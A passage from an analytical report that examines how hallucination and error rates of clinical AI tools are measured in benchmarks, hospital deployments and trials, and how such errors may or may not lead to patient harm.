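|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the stress test) | 66% | 44% | 33% |
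| 10% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.64% | 2.42% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2.06% | 2.04% | 1% |

A hospital that saw a false detail in one case out of 1,000 would gain little from the warning. The warning might even do more harm than good if it made the model doubt unusual details that were true. Most errors in real records are probably plausible, such as an old diagnosis that doctors have since ruled out. A model may be better or worse at noticing those than at noticing an invented disease.

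The same problem affects tests of how chatbots handle emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers for health questions. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 interactions in total. In some versions, for example, a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but sometimes told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two.

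OpenAI's charts for GPT-5 show much lower error rates. On HealthBench conversations about urgent situations, the rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o, 1.8% for the faster version of GPT-5 and 0.4% for the version with extended reasoning. The two tests used different products, cases and definitions of an error, so 0.4% and 52% could both be correct. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT fails people who have an emergency. Measuring that would require a sample of real emergencies, including subtle ones, with follow-up to find out what was wrong with each person.

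The 52% also comes from fewer independent cases than the 960 interactions might suggest. The interactions were 16 versions each of 60 cases, and only some of those cases were emergencies. If there were ten emergency cases and ChatGPT Health gave much the same advice on every version of each, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of about 50% would run from roughly 19% to 81%.

Real use could be safer than the test, because someone with worsening symptoms can ask again and the chatbot can ask for details that seem to be missing. It could also be more dangerous, because participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out relevant facts, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases stated them.

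Stress tests are useful even when the inputs are rare. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in 10,000 of them described an emergency, and 52% of those 23,000 people were under-triaged, about 12,000 people a week would be advised to wait when they should not. Even if the true rate were a tenth of that, about 1,200 people a week would get that advice. A developer doesn't need to know the exact rate to decide the failure is worth fixing.

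In its June announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to all ChatGPT users, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The announcement gives no under-triage rate, so readers can't tell how the new model would do on the 60 cases. Running them again would be a fair test of the claimed improvement, provided OpenAI had not trained the model on them.

### Choosing candidates and approving systems

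Researchers disagree about how much weight hospitals should give a good benchmark result when deciding whether to use a system. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that benchmarks should be used only to identify promising models. They say many top-scoring models have failed at seemingly related tasks in practice, while others with modest scores have brought clear clinical benefits. In an earlier version of the abstract, they made the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness".

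Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues are more optimistic. Their framework, MEDIC, tests models on several kinds of clinical task and treats the results as leading indicators of how a system will perform. The practical case for this is strong, because a hospital can't try every model on patients, and faults that a benchmark could quickly find should be found before a model is used in a clinic. In Chen and colleagues' audit, MEDIC also had the highest score of any clinical benchmark on the criteria specific to clinical use.

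Both positions support using benchmarks to rule out bad models. To make benchmarks better at this, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) recommends reporting separate scores for different abilities instead of one average, and choosing benchmarks that match the intended use. A model that is good at reading text but bad at reading scans might then be acceptable for drafting letters but not for radiology.

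Zhang, Jeong and colleagues make the better argument about approval. Economists trust a leading indicator, such as building permits, because they have compared its past values with what the economy did next. Medical benchmarks have almost no such record. The correlations of about 0.6 mostly relate one test to another. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models identified 95% of conditions on their own, but people using them identified fewer than 35%. Developers could start to build a record by publishing a system's benchmark scores before a hospital adopts it and its error rate there afterwards.

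## Error rates measured in working hospital systems

Several health systems have counted the errors in text that AI tools wrote about real patients. Most of these tools run inside the electronic health record, the software where staff keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. Epic, a leading seller of this software, now includes AI chart summaries. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation of these tools, reports that clinicians use the summaries more than 16 million times a month.

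### Epic's summaries: 11.79% of claims

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' notes, in a health system with seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI agent that split summaries into individual claims and flagged hallucinations. They developed the agent on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

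The agent agreed with the physicians on all but nine of the 295 claims in the five validation summaries (96.95%). Nine disagreements are many compared with the number of hallucinations, since the agent would have flagged only about 35 claims at its usual rate. The true number of hallucinations would then range from 26 (8.8%), if all nine disagreements were false alarms, to 44 (14.9%), if all nine were hallucinations the agent missed.

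The correction for a judge's errors gives a similar spread.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 13.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 12.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 10.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.0% |

All four rows are compatible with the validation result, because a true disagreement rate of nearly 6% could produce nine disagreements in 295 claims. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since the claims came from only five summaries.

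Yesil Science writes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, but the validation doesn't support a figure that precise. Even at 8%, an average summary would contain about five hallucinations.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so the tool didn't necessarily miss 94% of the information, but it can't report a fact that appears only in a note it didn't use.

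The researchers also had the tool regenerate summaries and compared 385 pairs. The two versions had the same wording in 32.7% of pairs and the same meaning in 37.9%. Two different summaries can both be accurate, for example by picking out different facts, but a doctor who finds no errors in one version can't assume that a colleague will see the same text. In the same evaluation, 97.8% of surveyed clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

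### ChatEHR: 2.33 unsupported claims per summary

Stanford Medicine built its own chatbot, ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues describe its first three months of general use, from September 2025, in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026). In that time, 1,075 trained users held about 23,000 sessions, and about 30% of their queries were requests for summaries.

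The researchers checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations, using a method adapted from VeriFact. A program split each summary and the patient's record into 500-character pieces. For each summary piece, it found up to 200 similar pieces of the record, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether these supported every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece.

The average summary had 2.33 unsupported claims. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which the study defines as statements with no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradict the record. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so some others must have had far more than the average. Most of the errors the researchers read from an earlier pilot involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the purpose of a care plan. In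 one kind of error, the chatbot confused tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem.

Shah and colleagues report errors per summary, while the Epic evaluation reports errors per claim. If ChatEHR's summaries also had about 60 claims each, its error rate per claim would be about 4%, roughly a third of the Epic tool's. But ChatEHR's users write their own requests, so its summaries may be much shorter or longer.

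Some of the 2.33 are probably false alarms. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a similar judge on Scout, a Duke Health tool that searches patients' records and cites its sources. Their judge, GPT-4.1, also used a method adapted from VeriFact. They then checked by hand all 187 claims in five Scout outputs from trial tasks on real charts.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Supported by the record, according to people |
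|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 170 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 |

The automated judge marked 17 of 187 claims from Scout as errors (9.1%), while human reviewers marked six (3.2%). Two of those six were true but lacked a proper citation. The judge had missed evidence in the chart or misinterpreted Scout's paraphrases, and it sometimes flagged the omission of facts irrelevant to the question.

If the same share of ChatEHR's flags were false, the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8. Five outputs are too few to justify that correction, and ChatEHR's judge is a different model. But a hospital could check a few hundred flagged claims by hand with fairly little effort, and the result might change its published rate more than any improvement to the tool.

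### Stanford's discharge summaries: hallucinations in 2%

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries. The pilot ran on a 24-bed unit for ten weeks, from August to October 2025. Each morning, the unit's 11 physicians received an email with drafts for all their patients. They could ignore the drafts, and the researchers asked them to report any errors they found.

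The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). If the unit was full every day, the system produced nearly 1,700 drafts, although many were successive versions for the same patient. The 100 reviewed summaries may therefore differ from the rest, depending on when physicians responded.

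The physicians also rated the harm that unedited drafts could cause. They gave 88 ratings of no harm, 21 of mild harm and one of moderate harm. These total 110, so some summaries probably received more than one rating. The draft rated as moderately harmful correctly said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated problem. A reader might have thought the original infection still needed treatment, but independent reviewers judged that the draft posed no risk.

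Jill Hughes of TechTarget quotes the study's conclusion that, with suitable guardrails, such systems "may be deployed safely in clinical settings". The pilot offers some support for this, especially since physicians could correct every draft. But while none of 100 summaries received a severe-harm rating, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Stanford kept the tool in routine use for another six months, then turned it off because its record supplier was about to introduce a similar one.

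### AI scribes: hallucinations in 11.5% of notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 volunteer physicians, who assessed 356 of the notes. They rated each error's potential for harm if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

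| Type of error | Notes affected (of 356) | Notes with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. These errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to take aspirin that was not in the doctor's plan. If the assessed notes were typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with such an error in two months. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often dangerous.

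Asgari and colleagues' study of mock consultations found 0.42 hallucinations per note, so the real consultations appear to have produced fewer. The checking method may explain the difference. Taylor and colleagues' physicians relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, rather than comparing each sentence with a transcript, and they filled in the form in a median of 38 seconds.

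The 11.5% also seems to exclude the mildest hallucinations. Taylor and colleagues give invented advice about substance abuse as an example of an error rated 0, but they count every 0 as "no concerns". Counting every unsupported statement in the same notes would give a higher rate.

### Clinical advice in Kenya: hallucinations in 3.4% of responses

Hospitals and clinics also use AI to give clinicians advice, which may be riskier than drafting notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied one such tool, running on GPT-4o, in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, could press a button to get comments on their notes. They used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, and a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of them.

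The panel found hallucinations, which the study defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 responses (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). The most common clear cause was misreading drug names and abbreviations. For example, the model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Synthetic tests could easily miss this problem because researchers who write test cases usually spell such terms out. The model also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

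Potentially harmful recommendations were more than twice as common as hallucinations. The panel found them in 115 responses (7.8%) and considered 37 of these (2.5% of all responses) a major safety concern. Most often, the tool recommended an inappropriate medicine or failed to mention an important possible diagnosis. Removing every hallucination would still have left at least 65 of the 115 potentially harmful responses.

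The panel also found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes (37%), and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 (9%). This is a strong case for giving these clinicians some kind of help. It doesn't show that the model was five times as safe, because the initial notes were unfinished and the model had read them before it responded.

### Doctors and model judges find different numbers of errors

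| System | Judge | Sample | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic IP Insights | AI agent | 671 summaries | 11.79% of claims, or about 7 per summary |
| ChatEHR | Language model | 719 summaries | 0.73 per summary, plus 1.60 inaccuracies |
| MedAgentBrief | Physicians using the drafts | 100 summaries | 2% of summaries, plus inaccuracies in 20% |
| AI scribe at UC Davis | Physicians who saw the patients | 356 notes | 11.5% of notes |
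| Advice tool in Kenya | Panel of physicians | 1,469 responses | 3.4% of responses |

The two automatic judges found far more errors per document than the physicians did. Differences in the systems and tasks may explain part of the gap, but faults in both kinds of judge would also produce it. Model judges check every claim and flag some correct ones as errors, while busy doctors overlook small errors or don't think them worth reporting. The true rates may well lie between what the two would find.

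A hospital that wants to compare its own system with a published figure would need to have the same judge assess both systems. If its doctors report hallucinations in 3% of summaries, the system is not necessarily better than Epic's, because doctors might have reported a similar figure for Epic's summaries.

### Comparisons with doctors' own summaries

Doctors also leave things out and make mistakes, so a hospital needs to know whether AI summaries are worse than the ones its doctors write. The most favourable result for AI comes from a study of five London hospital sites, described by Yesil (2026) in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. Physicians checked 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full records of patients admitted in 2022 and 2023, and scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information.

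| Part of the summary | AI summaries scoring 3 or more for harm | Clinicians' summaries scoring 3 or more for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

Reviewers were also 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve the AI summaries with minor edits or none. The result is more impressive because the model was small and old. However, the researchers generated the AI summaries from old records, not during live shifts, and the median hospital stay was only three days. The model might do worse with patients who stay longer, because they have more notes to summarise. A quarter of the AI summaries still had a harm score of 3 or more, which is too many to send them out without someone reading them first.

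A Dutch comparison was less favourable to AI. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) collected 292 summaries that physicians at one academic hospital had written during one week in April 2025. Epic's tool, running on GPT-4o, generated a second summary for each patient. The hospital was not yet using the tool routinely, and nobody edited its output. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair without knowing which summary was AI-generated.

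The AI and physician summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness, which count equally towards the total. They averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians' summaries. A shorter summary may not make up for leaving out a new medicine that a family doctor needs to know about. Of the 20 AI summaries with the lowest completeness scores, nine lacked the management plan and five lacked details of medication.

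The difference is clearer in the clinicians' trust ratings. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine AI summaries and none by physicians. Mehri and colleagues note that raters may have recognised the AI's style, which could have affected their trust.

The raters reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the patients' full records. They could have noticed an absurd statement or a contradiction within the summary, but not a plausible follow-up appointment that the model had invented. The study is therefore good evidence about omissions that a reader can notice and weak evidence about faithfulness errors. The London reviewers had the records and could look for both.

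*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* measured how much physicians edited draft hospital course summaries for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. To meet a quality standard, they changed an average of 31.5% of the text in AI drafts and 44.8% of the text in physicians' drafts. The paper concludes that the AI drafts were of higher quality. But senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

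A well-written draft may need little rewriting and still contain a wrong date, so hospitals should be careful about using the amount of editing to monitor errors. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the scribe's notes and left 14.9% of notes unedited. The unedited notes may have had no errors, or physicians may not have read them closely.

### Why user reports undercount errors

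The cheapest way to monitor a live system is to let users report its mistakes. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, tried this with an assistant at a university hospital linked to the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, but feedback fell. Griot and colleagues conclude that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

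Error rates based on user reports can be misleading. Suppose 200 of 2,000 summaries contain an error. Users notice half of these errors and report one in ten of those they notice, so the hospital receives ten reports. The reported error rate is 0.5%, although the true rate is 10%. If users later report only one in twenty of the errors they notice, the hospital receives five reports for the next 2,000 summaries. Errors appear to have fallen by 50% even though the system has not changed.

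Few users give feedback, even when the tool makes it easy. At Stanford, only about 5% of ChatEHR's users clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. At Duke, Scout's users rated 277 of 6,641 responses (4.2%). The people who respond may also be unrepresentative of all users. Of the rated Scout responses, 62.5% got 4 or 5 out of 5, but Gao and colleagues note that low ratings often also served as a way to report problems. Satisfied users may not have bothered to rate responses, so ratings could make a tool look worse than it is.

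Ratings measure satisfaction as well as accuracy. Of the feedback on ChatEHR's summaries of patient histories, 72.6% was positive, although the model judge flagged at least two unsupported claims in half of all summaries. Some of those flags may have been false, and a doctor can find a summary useful despite a wrong date.

Physicians' written comments can reveal problems that their ratings miss. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tested an early version of Epic's summary tool at UC San Diego before its launch. They rated 208 summaries and commented on 147. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. Some of the criticisms were of summaries that the physicians had rated positively. One summary described the narrowing of a heart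 valve as moderate when it was severe according to the note.

These physicians had agreed to evaluate the tool and could open the original notes. A doctor in a hurry is less likely to notice an omission, because finding one means reading the notes that the summary was supposed to replace. User reports will therefore tend to undercount omissions more than other errors. They are still useful for finding new kinds of error, and a single report of a dangerous error can justify a correction.

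### Rates before and after launch

Of these systems, ChatEHR comes closest to having a test result and an error rate in live use that were measured the same way. Shah and colleagues applied the same method to summaries from a pilot with about 150 users and to summaries from general use.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
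| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The error rates during the pilot and after wider rollout are nearly the same, and chance could explain the small improvement. This is encouraging because pilot users are often enthusiasts who might write better requests than their colleagues. A hospital that runs a similar pilot has some reason to expect its error rate to hold when more people start using the tool.

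The pilot already had real clinicians asking their own questions about real patients, so the comparison can't show whether a rate from synthetic queries would have held in practice. Stanford used benchmark results when choosing models for ChatEHR, but Shah and colleagues found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring a chatbot whose users can ask anything.

The other systems also lack comparable error rates from before and during clinical use. Before the MedAgentBrief pilot, a jury of models checked drafts for key facts that clinicians wanted included, according to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*. During the pilot, physicians instead reported the errors they noticed. The Dutch hospital now uses Epic's tool in routine care, but physicians there must review and edit the drafts, so an error rate for the final summaries would partly reflect their editing.

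No hospital system described here has published both a hallucination rate from synthetic queries and a live rate measured the same way. Stanford already has the automated judge and the live rate, so it would only need to run ChatEHR on a set of invented patient records to produce both.

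## From a wrong sentence to a harmed patient

An error in a summary or a drafted reply harms a patient only if several other things happen afterwards. For one use of a tool, the risk can be written as a product of five probabilities:

harm per use = P(error) × P(important) × P(missed) × P(changes care) × P(injures)

A hallucination study measures only P(error), the chance that the output contains an error. The later terms are the chances that the error is clinically important, that the reader misses it, that it changes the patient's care, and that the change injures the patient, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

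If the other four terms stayed the same, halving the errors would halve the harm. But people tend to check a tool less closely when it is usually right. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a new version makes half as many errors, but its readers trust it more and miss twice as large a share of the important ones.

| Step | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
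| Contain an error | 800 (8%) | 400 (4%) |
| The error is important | 200 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| The reader misses it | 60 (30%) | 60 (60%) |
| It changes care | 12 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| The change injures the patient | 1.2 (10%) | 1.2 (10%) |

The published reduction would be 50%, and the number of injured patients would be the same.

Careless reading can offset a reduction in errors only up to a limit, because readers can't miss more than 100% of the errors that remain. If readers miss 30% of errors at the start, any reduction above 70% means fewer errors get past them, even if they miss every remaining one. If they miss only 5% at the start, a 90% reduction could bring no benefit, because missing half of the remaining errors would also let through 5% of the original number. Hospitals whose doctors check drafts carefully therefore have the most to lose if those doctors stop checking.

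### Important errors and unread ones

The share of errors that count as important depends on the threshold used. Only 2.5% of the errors in Williams and colleagues' emergency summaries had the potential to cause permanent harm, but 44% of the hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' mock consultations could have changed a diagnosis or treatment.

Many errors also never reach a reader. Chin and colleagues randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to use Epic's chart summaries or to work as usual for 90 days in early 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), the tool wrote 74,474 summaries and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. If clinicians read only the summaries they interacted with, the rate of harm per summary written would be about a seventh of the rate per summary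 read. Clinicians with the tool reported a lower workload and less burnout, but those results don't measure errors or patients' health.

### Errors that readers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Biro and colleagues (2025) looked for its effects in a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

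The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made similar mistakes when writing their own replies. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read the messages. In live use, clinicians seem more selective. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly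 always had to edit drafts before sending them. Some bad drafts probably go unused, which would lower the risk, but an edited draft may still contain its original error.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, the NYU Langone study in which AI drafts needed less editing than physicians' drafts, tested editing under time pressure. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited summaries of 100 admissions from December 2023. For each admission, a resident had ten minutes to review the patient's record and three minutes to edit a pair of summaries, one written by a physician and the other by Epic's tool, without knowing which was which. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

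On scales spanning ten points, the summaries that began as AI drafts scored 3.00 points better for completeness and 0.98 points worse for confabulations, the study's term for made-up statements. Overall scores were about the same.

William Small, the study's lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review that AI text can convince clinicians that it is correct and that busy people are particularly prone to automation bias. This is plausible, but the study did not measure automation bias. The residents could have trusted a summary because a machine wrote it only if they recognised its style. They may have trusted it because it read well, or the AI drafts may have contained more false statements before editing. The senior physicians compared only the edited versions, so their ratings can't separate these explanations.

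NYU Langone has since linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from, which should make checking quicker. It also plans a randomised trial, which Small says will assess the quality of notes and the time clinicians spend on them.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more recent trial, which appeared as a preprint in October 2026 and followed individual errors from the draft to the final document. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge papers drafted by a language model or assembled from standard templates. The analysis covered 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts and 59 without. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

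| Type of error | In the AI drafts | Removed by clinicians | Left in the final papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 (18%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 (73%) |

The 95% confidence intervals for the shares left in are wide, about 5% to 40% for additions and 50% to 89% for abbreviations, but they don't overlap. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to spot than an addition because the notes do contain the abbreviation, and the wrong expansion can look reasonable. Misread abbreviations and drug names were also the most common clear cause of hallucinations in the earlier Kenyan study of clinical advice.

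These counts show that the benefit of reducing draft errors depends on their type. Suppose a new method halved the unsupported additions, from 22 to 11. The drafts would contain 25% fewer errors, but the errors left in the final papers would fall by only 10%, from 20 to 18, because clinicians would have removed most of those additions anyway. Halving the abbreviation errors would also reduce draft errors by 25%, but the errors left in the final papers would fall by 40%, from 20 to 12.

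No discrepancy in the 117 final records was rated seriously consequential. For the 58 records that began as AI drafts, this is compatible with a true rate of such records of up to 6.2%. Families understood the information about equally well in both groups. The trial did not follow the children's health after discharge, so it does not show whether discrepancies in the signed records harmed them.

### Advice that health workers liked

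In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied the next step, the decision about care, for 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined each patient and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after receiving a language model's comments. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, in a version from September 2024, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

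A physician then independently saw and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Because nobody carried out the health workers' plans, the study could measure only their decisions and not the effects on patients' health.

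The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the revised plans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missing medicines became slightly less common, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. There was weak evidence that the most harmful plans became rarer, by about one percentage point, which could matter more than all the other effects if it is real.

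Testing did not become better targeted. The table gives each figure as a share of the patients included in the analysis for that condition.

| Condition | Tests for patients without the condition, before and after advice | Patients with the condition but no test, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% → 48.3% | 0.3% → 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% → 10.7% | 3.7% → 3.4% |
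| Anaemia | 8.2% → 13.4% | 10.0% → 9.8% |

The model's advice prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. It had no significant effect on the number of missed cases. Among patients with laboratory results, the revised plans added 27 anaemia tests, one of which was positive. Testing 27 of the screened patients at random would have found about three cases on average, although it would have found one or none about a fifth of the time.

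The health workers in the Nigerian study were poor at telling good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. Just over half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. Abaluck and colleagues' counts imply that the health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. GPT-5 sorted the suggestions using the physician's plan as the standard, so some of the "bad" advice may have been sound. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had similar trouble choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

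Raman and colleagues use the study to illustrate the danger of relying on a proxy, in this case health workers' opinions of the advice. Written records can be a misleading proxy too. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 patients from the notes alone. Most of these patients' plans had serious problems or had changed a lot. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had seen these patients found a fall of only 3.6 points, which was not significant.

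The academics had more training and may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics thought extra treatment was more valuable. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any study that assesses care only from the notes.

### Better notes and similar health in Nairobi

Two studies of AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, measured patients' health outcomes. The tool runs on GPT-4o and checks the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

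*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, nearly 40,000 in all. Penda had randomly assigned the 106 clinicians to the two groups within each clinic. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

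In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool had less effect at first because clinicians often left the problems behind red alerts unresolved. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left them unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues for whom the software recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers, and they acted on the alerts more often. The benefit therefore depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts as well as on the model's error rate.

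Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of health outcomes in 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms.

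| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That is misleading without mentioning the adjustment, because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

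The trial was also too small to measure rare harm. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The formula for comparing two groups gives a similar total. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering by clinician. At the invented rate of 1.2 injuries per 10,000 uses, the expected number of patients injured by hallucinations in the trial's AI group would be about 0.5, so no trial of this size could show whether a new version had halved that number.

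The notes did improve. Across 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool, and the same was true of the treatment plan. This is weaker evidence of better care than it appears, because the two sets of reviewers in Nigeria disagreed with each other. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

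The Nairobi clinicians also often failed to follow good advice fully, which is the opposite of automation bias. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. There were too few bad alerts to account for most of these responses, so most must have involved good advice that clinicians followed only partly or not at all.

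### Imperfect tools that helped

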